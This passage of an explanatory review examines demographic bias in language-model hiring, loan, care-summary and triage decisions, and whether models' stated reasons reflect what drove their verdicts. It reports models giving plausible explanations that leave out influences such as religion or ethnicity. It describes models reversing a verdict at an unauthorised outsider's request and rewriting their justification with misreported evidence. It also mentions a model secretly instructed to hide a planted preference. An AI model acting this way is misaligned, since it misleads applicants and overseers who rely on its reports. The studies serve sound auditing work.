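Ways of speaking also differ between countries. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the United Kingdom and Ireland answering five general interview questions. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities and employers with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated the 194 usable transcripts from 1 to 5 on hireability, overall impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

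Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower scores on everything except self-promotion, where only GPT-4o showed a significant difference. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones. After the researchers adjusted for sentence length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and hedging or assertive words, the British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling.

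Rao and colleagues tested the effect of names by giving each of 50 Indian transcripts eight different names, which varied in the sex, region (northern or southern) and caste (higher or lower) they suggested. GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly by caste or region, and the small differences by sex disappeared in follow-up comparisons. An employer who ran only this test would not discover that the model scored Indian candidates lower as a group.

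But the gap between the countries may not be bias. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' own university, while half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had more experience to talk about. The adjustment did not include age or experience. Everyone in the British group also spoke English as a first language, and transcription software makes more mistakes with some accents. When the researchers checked 30% of the transcripts, most of the errors were in names, which they had already removed, but the other errors could have lowered some scores.

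For a fairer comparison, people who know both Indian and British English could write a version of the same answer in each, keeping the facts the same, and the model could score both. Any consistent gap would then come from style. The employer would still have to decide whether style matters for the job. One of the criteria was whether the candidate told "a clear and concise story", and storytelling had the largest gap. That may be reasonable to ask of a salesperson, but it is hard to see why a backend engineer should be rejected over it.

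### Personal details and time away from work

Removing the name from a CV leaves many other clues to a person's background, such as languages, hobbies and voluntary work. An applicant's college can also suggest their race. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs with added details of this kind. In one part of the experiment, each model compared a CV containing these details with a neutral CV that had the same qualifications and was for the same job. The researchers repeated every comparison with the order reversed, and counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

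A win rate other than 0.5 in such a test does not by itself show group bias, because an extra line about voluntary work can make any candidate look more active. It is more useful to compare the win rates for different groups' details, but the details have to be equally relevant. Keeping a temple's accounts is evidence of bookkeeping skill and singing in a church choir is not, so a fair test would compare keeping a temple's accounts with keeping a church's.

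Disability often shows up in a file as missing activity. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* describes a lawsuit in which Meta employees allege that the company scored productivity from keystrokes, computer activity and use of AI tools, then relied on the scores to choose whom to lay off. They say this disproportionately affected people on medical or parental leave, because they couldn't build up a score while away. These are allegations, but someone who works at the same pace as a colleague and takes three months off will record a quarter less activity over the year.

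The employer could have a legitimate interest in how much people get done while at work. To distinguish that from a penalty for taking leave, it could divide each person's activity by the days they worked and see whether the gap disappears. Swapping the names on the productivity reports would not show whether people were being penalized for leave.

### The wording of the job advertisement

The size of a demographic gap can also depend on text that the applicant didn't write. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the wording of job advertisements. Six small open-weight models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The researchers stated the candidate's sex or race outright in the prompt and kept the qualifications the same.

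For the race test, the researchers wrote two versions of 20 advertisements. One used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other used phrases like "seamless cultural fit", which can be a polite way of asking for more people like the existing staff. The table shows the average ratings.

| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Drop |
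|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |

White candidates had the lowest average rating under both wordings, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger drops as a penalty on candidates who aren't White. The inclusive advertisements gave the other groups a large advantage, and the "cultural fit" wording removed most of it. Black candidates' advantage over White candidates, for example, fell from 1.29 points to 0.09.

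The results for sex have a similar problem. Women's average rating was 6.72 for advertisements with words like "competitive" and "decisive", and 7.53 for those with words like "collaborative" and "supportive". Men's ratings were 6.85 and 7.11. Women were only 0.13 points behind men with the competitive wording, and 0.42 ahead with the collaborative wording. The two sets of advertisements were also for different jobs, such as regional director and patient care coordinator, but the competitive wording still lowered women's ratings by 0.69 points when the models were given only the descriptions. The job titles made no significant difference on their own.

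The racial gap may have arisen because the model treated an advertisement that welcomes underrepresented candidates as a request to recommend them. Most employers who write such a sentence mean to encourage applications, not to change the scores. An auditor can check this explanation by repeating the test with an instruction to score only the listed qualifications. If the gap remains, the model is using race in a way the employer did not ask for. An audit also needs several advertisements, because a test with only one of these wordings could have found either a large racial gap or almost none.

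### Summaries and searches that come before the verdict

Suppose an employer has 1,000 CVs on file, 500 from each of two equally qualified groups. A search tool retrieves the 100 that best match the advertisement, 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. A language model then reads those 100 and shortlists 20% from each group, which is 12 people from the first and eight from the second. Swapping names on the CVs the model reads would reveal no bias, yet members of the second group are two-thirds as likely to be shortlisted as members of the first. The gap arose in the search, so judging the 100 retrieved CVs fairly cannot correct it.

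Wilson and Caliskan found a preference for White-associated names in this kind of search, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that Black men did worst. Swapping names would reveal this bias, but only if the auditor swapped them in the database and checked who reached the top 100.

A search tool can also rank applicants lower because they describe their work in different words from the advertisement. Sometimes the lower rank is right because the applicant lacks the experience. To check, an auditor can replace the applicant's phrases with equivalent ones from the advertisement and run the search again. If the applicant moves from 300th to 50th place, their original wording was lowering their rank.

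A summary changes what the decision-maker knows about a person without removing that person from the process. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested this with descriptions of older people's care needs from a London council. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a male and a female version of each description, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith" and the pronouns to match. An automatic check removed pairs with any other difference it could count. Four models then summarised both versions in each of the remaining 617 pairs at six different lengths.

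Llama 3 produced no significant differences between men and women, but Google's Gemma did. Gemma used the word "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, usually to describe a medical history, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them for men. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". A search for invented diagnoses found 18 across all the models' summaries, so the differences came mainly from details left out of the women's summaries.

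These examples are more striking than average. Gemma used terms for physical health about 5% more often for men than for women, so most pairs of summaries must have been fairly similar. Rickman did not measure how much care anyone would have received. Social workers usually assess people in person, which should correct some false impressions, but they may use a summary to decide whom to visit first.

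The results also show that a bias test can easily misidentify which group is disadvantaged. Two standard tools for measuring the tone of a text rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive. A more positive tone would help women in a job reference, but it may hurt them in a care record, because councils give more help to people who seem to be coping badly.

In this test there is no legitimate reason for the difference. Both versions describe the same needs, and Rickman had removed records that wouldn't make sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. In a full medical history, however, the patient's sex can affect which facts matter. To account for this, before seeing the model's summary of a record, clinicians could list the facts that any summary of it must include. An auditor could then check whether the model's summaries include those facts equally often for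 men and women.

Models can also influence a decision when they write a reference. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Kaplan and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 wrote recommendation letters. The letters for men used significantly more words about assertiveness and achievement, while those for women used more words about relationships. These differences may lead a reader to favour the men, even if that reader treats every candidate alike.

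### Stereotypes learned from feedback

A model can start with no bias about a group and develop one from the results of its own decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested this with a hiring game that psychologists had already run with people. The player works for the mayor of an invented city and fills 40 vacancies, one at a time. Each vacancy has four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and the player knows nothing else about them. After each choice, the player learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

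Suppose the first vacancy is for a doctor and the model picks the Tufa candidate. The hire succeeds, as nine in ten do. The model has one good result for the Tufa and no information about the other groups. It has been told to make as many good hires as possible, so when the next vacancy is for a teacher, another Tufa candidate looks like the safest choice. Each success strengthens the case for hiring the Tufa again, so the other groups get no chance to build a record.

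Bad luck is even harder to undo. If the model hires a Weki as a doctor and that hire fails, it may stop hiring Wekis as doctors and never see the nine in ten who would have succeeded, so the undeserved bad reputation can last indefinitely. An undeserved good reputation tends to correct itself, because the model keeps hiring from that group and will see some failures. Even if the model hired just one doctor from each of the four groups, there would be a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one would fail.

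Researchers call this a trade-off between exploring (trying something uncertain to learn about it) and exploiting (repeating what has worked). All the groups in this game are equally good, so repeating the choice doesn't hurt the employer, but it harms the groups that never get the better jobs.

To measure the result, Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four classes. Doctors and teachers are in one, for example, and janitors and cashiers in another. For each group, they took the share of its hires in each class and calculated the entropy, a measure of how widely the hires are spread:

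H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

Entropy is 2 when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, and 0 when they are all in one class. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, so it runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete segregation.

Random hiring gave an index of 0.25, because a small number of hires rarely divides evenly. Human players scored 0.84, and the newest models in the study averaged 1.39. A single group scores 0.84 when 70% of its hires are in one class, 20% in another and 10% in a third, and 1.39 when 85% are in one class and 15% in another. Tech Brew reports this as 65% more segregation than among humans, which is the ratio of the two scores. If we subtract the 0.25 that random hiring produces, the models showed nearly twice as much segregation as the people did.

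OpenAI's o3 had the highest index, at 1.83, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning, at 1.79. Qwen 2.5 72B with reasoning came closest to the human players, at 0.89. For most models, the group that got a given type of job varied between runs about as much as it did for people. This suggests that the models learned the pattern during the game rather than in training. Claude Sonnet 4's choices without reasoning varied less between runs, so the names or order of the groups may have influenced it.

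Newer and larger models sorted the groups into different types of job more than older ones from the same family. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. This is plausible, since a model that ignores feedback can't learn a stereotype from it. The older models could still be unfair despite their lower index, because the index measures only how groups are sorted between types of job. A model that gave all 40 jobs to the Tufa would score zero.

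Wu and colleagues told the models to try to be fair, listed equality among their values, or described the city as one that valued diversity. Each of these simple instructions reduced the sorting in only some models. Asking for reasoning before the answer made little difference. Raising the temperature also had little effect, reducing the index significantly in only one of the four models tested.

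Rewarding variety worked much better. The mayor added a bonus of 1/(1 + n) to each hire, where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. The first Tufa hired for a type of job earned one extra point, the second earned half a point and the third earned a third of a point. Most models then sorted the groups less than random hiring would, although Gemini remained biased. The bonus works because rotating the groups earns more points. That is harmless when everyone is equally likely to succeed, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it could reduce the number of successful hires when applicants differ in something relevant, such as education.

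The game probably exaggerates the risk in ordinary hiring because the players know only which group each person belongs to. In a similar game about placing refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by only 0.42. A CV contains much more information than either set of details. A tool that scores each CV in a fresh prompt, without learning what became of earlier applicants, can't form a stereotype in this way. The risk is greater for an AI agent that keeps a memory of past hires, or for an employer who puts examples of successful and unsuccessful staff in the prompt.

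Groups can have different success rates in reality, for instance because one has had better access to training. Wu and colleagues also tested a version in which each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. After 40 hires, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Doubling the number of hires did not help. This is only weak evidence of poor judgement, because even 80 hires allow only about five per group in each type of job, too few for anyone to reliably tell 90% from 75%. The result suggests that a model shouldn't draw conclusions about groups from so few hires, even when real differences exist.

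An employer can check for the problem by showing the model the same applicant with two different hiring histories. Earlier recruits from the applicant's group did well in one history and badly in the other, but their qualifications should be the same in both. If the applicant's score changes, the model is judging that person by how others in the group performed. Swapping names would miss this in a model with no hiring history, because the stereotype doesn't exist yet.

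### Recommendations for emergency patients

Some biases appear only when researchers test models on the questions that matter in a particular field. Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version left out the patient's background, and the other 31 added labels such as Black, homeless or high-income. The models gave more than 1.7 million answers to questions such as how urgently to treat the patient and which tests to order.

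Omar and colleagues compared the models' answers with doctors' judgements and with each model's answers to the unlabelled version. The models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental health assessment more often when the patient was labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the doctors considered necessary. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients, and often recommended basic tests or none for patients on low and middle incomes.

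Extra care can harm patients, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks and an unwanted psychiatric assessment can be humiliating. The labels can also be medically relevant. A doctor might admit a homeless patient with an infected wound because the patient has nowhere to keep it clean. Higher average rates of depression in a group might justify asking a patient one more question, but they would hardly justify a psychiatric assessment for someone with a broken wrist. Differences in care based on income are the hardest to defend, because income doesn't change what a scan would show.

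Clinicians could separate these cases by marking, before the test, which labels should affect which recommendations in each case. An unmarked change would count against the model. It would also help to ask separately what treatment the patient needs and what the patient could manage at home, because housing matters mainly for the second question.

The results need not conflict with those of Young and Matthews, who found no significant bias in how models assessed pain. Their main study covered only race and sex, and a model can rate two patients' pain equally and still order a scan for only the richer one.

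Reviews don't yet show how large such effects usually are. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* counts 16 studies that tested for gender bias, of which about 94% reported it. The count includes much older types of model and gives the same weight to a slight difference in wording as to a difference in treatment. Studies that find bias are also easier to publish than studies that don't. A hospital would learn more by taking the model it plans to use and testing it on the kinds of cases the hospital sees, with the labels in its own records.

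## Whether the stated reasons explain the verdict

A model that scores a CV can also write reasons for its verdict, which an employer can pass on to the applicant. Whether this makes the advice transparent depends on which of three standards the reasons are meant to meet. Reasons are plausible if a sensible reader would accept them as grounds for the verdict, faithful if they name the factors that determined it, and checkable if an outsider with the file can confirm them.

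Suppose a model rejects the backend engineer, stating that the CV shows no experience of automated testing. The reason is plausible because the advertisement asks for testing, and anyone can check it by reading the CV. But suppose the model shortlists the same CV under a different name. Then the name decided the outcome even though the stated reason was true, and checking that reason against the CV would not reveal this.

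*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful explanation. An incomplete explanation omits a factor that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites a factor that didn't. In the paper's example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job, a compassionate man of 54 and a woman of 26 with excellent problem-solving skills, and favours the woman by 74% to 26%. If the explanation cites her problem-solving but leaves out her age, which also helped her, it is incomplete. If her problem-solving made no difference, the explanation is unsound.

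Neither failure requires an intention to deceive. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. Most files contain reasonable grounds for either verdict, so the model can usually produce a plausible explanation for the one it gave. Reasoning that comes before the verdict can influence it, but may still omit other parts of the prompt that influenced it too.

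The reasons a model gives for a verdict are usually plausible but only partly reflect how it reached that verdict. An employer can make the advice more transparent by estimating, from many verdicts, how much weight the model gives each factor, or by having the model judge small items of evidence and then combining those judgments with a published rule.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasons. They call a factor an unverbalised bias if adding or removing it shifts decisions significantly in one direction, by McNemar's test on pairs of matched files, and the model cites it as a justification in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

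One study tested seven models on three tasks: inviting job candidates to interview (1,336 files), approving loans (2,500) and admitting students to a selective university (1,500). The models reasoned step by step before answering yes or no.

The search began by sorting each task's files into ten groups by similarity and taking three from each. Another model, OpenAI's o3, received these 30 files and proposed factors that might sway a biased reader. It did not see the tested models' answers. For each factor, a different model wrote two versions of a file, one with more of the factor and one with less. A quality check then removed 42% of the proposed factors because their two versions also differed in other ways.

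The researchers tested the remaining factors in several rounds, starting with 20 files per group and doubling that number each round. They dropped a factor if the tested model cited it too often or if the factor had almost no chance of reaching significance. They applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of factors.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Both replies discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as an insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Neither reply cited religion. Across all 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision differed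 between the two versions of an application.

The 12.4% figure probably understates how often the model cited religion when religion changed the verdict. The gap of 3.7 points is about 92 approvals, but the paper's p-value implies that roughly 350 applications got different verdicts in their two versions. The model judged each version only once, with some randomness, so many of those differences may have been run-to-run variation, which a faithful explanation would not attribute to religion. The model cited religion in about 43 of the 350 cases. If religion decided only 92 of them, the citation rate for those could be as high as 47%. That is above the threshold, but the model would still have omitted religion in more than half of them.

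The same objection only slightly weakens some of the other results. When the loan application stated the applicant's ethnicity, Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6.0 percentage points more often. By the same calculation, the decision changed for about 150 of 1,490 applications, with a net difference of about 89, and the model cited ethnicity in only two or three. The table gives further examples, each including a fact that the model described differently in the two versions of the same file.

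| Favoured version | Model and task | Gap in approvals | Cited in flipped cases | Fact described in two ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 points | 1.7% | A janitor's income of $156,564: possible fraud, or a strong income |
| Female | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 points | 10.9% | A test score of 1130: a significant hurdle, or perhaps not an accurate reflection of ability |
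| Formal wording | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 points | 2.4% | A loan for a holiday: a red flag, or a minor concern |
| Flawless English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 points | 1.0% | A credit score of 584: too low to approve, or offset by low debts |
| Spanish speaker | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 points | 11.8% | Administrative and technical support work: too little IT experience, or a useful breadth |

Both descriptions in each row are plausible. A loan officer might well ask how a janitor earns $156,564, and an applicant who received only that explanation would have no reason to suspect that ethnicity had made a difference.

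Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" in a descriptive sense, for any systematic shift in decisions that a detail of the file causes. They leave open whether the shift is unfair, which someone else has to decide. An employer with Spanish-speaking customers may welcome the model's preference for applicants who speak Spanish, although the job description in this test didn't ask for it. Approving a loan because of the applicant's religion is much harder to defend.

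The 30% threshold is arbitrary, but moving it would change little. Of the 1,185 combinations of factor and model that produced flips, only about 8% had citation rates between 20% and 40%. The researchers also checked the method by secretly instructing a model to favour certain applicants and hide the preference. The search found 34 of the 40 planted biases. But it can find only factors that o3 proposes, so finding nothing wouldn't show that a model's stated reasons were complete.

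Most of the influences tested appeared in the models' stated reasons. Changing a job candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20 points, and the model cited location in every case where the change flipped the decision. On the loan task, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct responded significantly to 107 factors and cited 104 of them often enough to pass the threshold. QwQ-32B, which has the same base model but more training in reasoning, cited 96 of 99. Training a model to reason at length therefore made no visible difference to the share of factors it disclosed. The threshold is low, however, because a model can pass it while leaving a factor out of its reasons for two-thirds of the decisions that factor flipped.

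Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary replies, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. For university applicants, Grok sometimes cited race as an argument for admission. For loans, it noted the applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The search counts both as disclosure, so it misses a model that calls race irrelevant but lets it change the decision. Grok's low number of unverbalised biases shows that it mentions race more often. That helps an auditor know where to look, but Grok's account of how race affected the decision may still be wrong.

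### Predicting the model's other decisions

If reasons describe how a model decides, they should help someone predict its next decision. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The models judged questions such as whether an employee would soon leave, whether a patient had heart disease and whether a person earned over $50,000. In most tasks, the two cases were real records that differed in one or two details. Five other models were given the first case and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case, once without that model's explanation and once with it.

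The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. The explanations improved predictions for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations a different model wrote for the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's reasons contain some information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

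But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which killed the men and spared the women. The principle was a plausible reason for the first answer, but the second answer contradicted it.

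These results are compatible with religion having a hidden influence on loan decisions. An explanation that names income and debt can help predict most of a model's decisions, and leaving out a factor that shifts 3.7% of approvals would barely affect the score. Mayne and colleagues tested whether demographic details posed a special problem. In the income task, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the second person differed in sex, race or age. They were about 40% more likely to mislead when the person's education differed, probably because how much education counts is hard to describe in a few sentences.

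### Checking the reasons against the file

An auditor can discover that a stated reason is false without knowing what caused the verdict. Roy and colleagues compared models' decisions and reasons before and after an outsider with no authority over the decision asked for a different outcome. The qualifications in the CV stayed the same. In 2,191 comparisons, the original decision was the opposite of the one requested. The models reversed their decision in 93 of these, and in all 93 a new fault appeared in the justification. When the models kept their decision, new faults appeared in only eight of 2,098 comparisons.

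In one example, the model changed its decision on a requirement from "not met" to "met" and rewrote its explanation to match, so someone who saw only the new version would have found reasons that fit the decision. In another, the model reversed its decision but still gave reasons for the original one, so a reader could see the contradiction without the CV.

The figure of 93 out of 93 is not very surprising. If the evidence and the rules support a rejection, an unauthorised shortlisting has to come with misreported evidence, a misapplied rule or reasons that don't fit the decision. The result is still useful because it means comparing the reasons with the CV could catch this kind of interference. Such a comparison would not catch a model whose choice between two defensible readings of a debt ratio depended on the applicant's religion. Roy and colleagues say their check concerns observable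 consistency and does not establish whether the explanation matches the model's internal computation.

Models also make false statements about a file when nobody is interfering. In a pilot for *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, about 32% of specific complaints about missing information were wrong because the profile contained the information. The models were small and the "candidates" were possible answers to trivia questions, such as films, so the rate for job applications could be quite different. An employer can measure its own rate by having someone check a sample of rejected CVs for each item the model said was missing.

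### Estimating the weights from many verdicts

Researchers can also study what influences a model's verdicts by examining the verdicts themselves instead of the stated reasons. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this for a European marketplace where companies hire freelancers. They invented 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of chosen levels of skill, experience, price, reputation and other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each profile against 16 project descriptions, on a ten-point scale for the probability of being hired. Because each attribute varied independently of the others, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the score.

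The reference profile was a strong one that matched the project and had a good reputation on the platform. Compared with it, too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, no reputation by 1.2, skills far from those requested by 0.7, and wanting to work remotely on an on-site project by 0.5.

Suppose Ana matches the reference profile except that she has one year of experience when the project asks for five. Her estimated score is 2.25 points below the reference. Ben has enough experience, but he is new to the platform, has the wrong skills and wants to work remotely. His score is 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.4 points below the reference, almost the same as Ana's. A company that needs the right skills by Monday could reasonably object that Ana should be well ahead. It wouldn't need to read any explanations to do so, because the weights show how much each shortcoming counts relative to the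 others.

This simple addition accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. The weights also showed that asking for less than the client's budget lowered a freelancer's score, as asking for more did, which many clients might not expect. In this case the stated reasons matched the weights, since the model wrote that a low rate might indicate limited experience. A company that knows this can decide whether to penalise freelancers for low rates.

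The average effect of a woman's or an Arabic name was close to zero, but the weights given to the criteria differed between groups. At the reference profile, an Arabic man's name lowered the score by 0.026 points. Compared with men with European names, these candidates lost a further 0.068 points for having no reputation but lost 0.071 fewer points for having too little experience. An Arabic man's name would therefore lower the score of an experienced freelancer with no reputation by about 0.09 points and raise that of an inexperienced but well-reviewed one by about 0.05. These effects are tiny compared with the penalty for inexperience, but an audit of average effects would have missed them.

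The method finds weights only for attributes that the researchers vary, so if they leave religion out of the profiles, it can't find a weight for religion. The estimates also apply only to the model tested and the way it was asked. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the model rank profiles side by side, skills and demographic details carried more weight. Because the weights are averages over thousands of invented people, they can show a rejected freelancer what usually counts, but not exactly what decided their own case.

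Weights estimated from a model's choices can also be used to check its stated reasons. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and the model had to name the attribute that mattered most. The researchers estimated the weights from 400 problems per topic and applied them to 100 new ones. To find the main driver of a choice, they multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the two options' ratings. For example, if safety has a weight of 0.8 and one drug is two levels safer, safety contributes 1.6 in that drug's favour.

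The weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute the model named was the main driver in only 61%. Agreement ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policy. Some of the mismatch comes from the method, because the weights got about a fifth of the choices wrong, and when two attributes contribute almost equally, either is a fair answer. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their reasons were far from random. The options weren't people, and nobody has shown that agreement would be as high for CVs.

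An employer could ask a model how heavily it weighs each of a candidate's attributes, but would need to compare the answers with the model's actual choices before relying on them. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes such a comparison. The researchers trained models to apply known weights to choices such as which of two flats to buy, asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, and compared the answers with weights estimated from 5,000 choices.

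### Combining items of evidence under a published rule

An employer can have the model judge separate items of evidence and use a written rule to turn those judgements into a verdict, which avoids having to reconstruct how the model weighed the evidence. Alsayed tested a rule of this kind on the invented interview answers described earlier. The model marks each of three criteria as positive, negative or insufficient and supplies a quotation. Software then checks that the quoted words occur in the answer. A candidate with three confirmed positives advances, one with any confirmed negative does not, and all others go to further assessment.

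Suppose an applicant for a customer support job describes a customer who paid twice: "I looked up both payments and refunded the second one the same day." The employer has three criteria.

| Criterion | Quotation | Mark | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes the facts | "looked up both payments" | Positive | 4 |
| Solves the problem | "refunded the second one the same day" | Positive | 4 |
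| Confirms with the customer | None | Insufficient | 1 |

Under the rule, the interviewer should ask whether the applicant contacted the customer. Alsayed compared the rule with a simpler method that scores each criterion from 1 to 4 and advances anyone who averages at least 3. This applicant averages exactly 3 and would advance, because two good scores make up for the missing one. Either policy could suit an employer. With the written rule, the applicant can see which policy the employer chose and which criterion caused the delay.

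The experiment gave no evidence that the rule made the verdicts more accurate. Of 216 answers, the averaging method decided 154, and three of its verdicts differed from the reference verdicts. The full procedure, which also withheld verdicts that changed with the wording, decided 184, and seven differed. AI helped produce the reference verdicts, so a difference isn't necessarily a mistake. Ten of the 11 verdicts withheld by the wording check had matched the reference, which suggests that the check mostly delayed acceptable decisions.

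How the model marks each item remains hidden. If the applicant had added, "I don't ring people once they have their money back," the software could confirm the quotation but not establish whether it shows poor service or a sensible use of time. Because of a name, the model could mark those words as negative for one applicant and insufficient for another. Under the published rule, the first applicant would be rejected and the second would get another chance. The model could also fail to detect that the evidence for a criterion is missing, as some models often did in Roy and colleagues' checklists.

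The hidden judgement is at least smaller and easier to test. An auditor can change the name, keep the quotation the same and see whether the mark changes. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) used a similar design to compare four models on hiring. Each model judged candidates on seven criteria, including required skills, experience and education, and the same fixed formula converted every model's judgements into a score from 0 to 100. Any difference between models in a candidate's score therefore came from their judgements on the criteria.

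Putting a quotation beside each mark works best when the employer can list in advance what counts as evidence. With a vague criterion such as "shows integrity", the quotation would only make the model's own standard look more objective than it is.

### Whether imperfect reasons help people contest a decision

Stated reasons can arguably be useful even if they don't accurately reflect how the model reached its verdict. A rejected applicant wants to know what to correct, what to improve or whom to complain to, and a true but incomplete reason may be enough for that.

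*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested part of this reply using decisions with known grounds. Software applied fixed rules, some for access to computer systems and others for American food assistance, student aid and public housing. Twenty language models then explained the refusals. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for refusal. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

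An explanation shows an applicant how to reverse a refusal only if it cites at least one fact from each independent ground for refusal, and the applicant can change those facts. If there are two grounds, one correct reason is not enough, because the other ground would still justify refusal. Where several grounds applied, explanations from the five leading commercial models met this standard in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smaller open models, which have 8 to 21 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). With four or more grounds, the leading models averaged 84%.

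All 14 open models that had started below 90% improved, by 14 to 61 percentage points, when asked for every rule that caused the refusal. Asking what the person should change did not help the three small models given that instruction. They usually proposed a definite change, but making exactly that change would have reversed the decision only 17% to 21% of the time. Checking whether the reasons were true did not reveal the problem either. Arunkumar V asked three models to judge the explanations, and they rated 84% to 89% as correct or nearly so, with little difference between explanations that would have helped the person reverse the decision and those that wouldn't.

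So the reply holds for strong models with clear rules, which is the easiest case. An employer who uses a published rule can do better by having software list every ground without a model's help. Under Alsayed's rule, each confirmed negative is enough to stop a candidate, so a rejection letter should list all of them.

The reply is weaker when the model itself weighs the evidence, because supplying what was missing may not change its verdict. In Roy and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the backend engineer slightly higher without the evidence of automated testing, so an engineer who learned that testing was missing and added it might gain nothing. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* tested such repairs by adding the fact that a model had called missing. In one of three experiments, this moved the model's choice towards the rejected option significantly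 more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. In the other two, the difference was not significant.

Imperfect reasons are most useful for correcting factual mistakes. If a rejection letter cites a missing licence that is in fact listed on page two of the CV, the applicant can point to it, and the employer can settle the matter without knowing anything about the model.

Stated reasons are least useful when the model omits something that influenced its verdict. When the application described the janitor as Caucasian, the model flagged his income as possible fraud. If the law gave him a right to an explanation, he would receive the paragraph about his income, and he might get the loan after answering it with payslips. But he would not learn that the same model had approved an otherwise identical application from an African American janitor, and neither would a human reviewer who saw only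 his file. Someone would have to submit both versions to discover that, and an applicant with one file and one verdict can rarely do so.

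## Changing the model or the workflow to reduce bias and inconsistency

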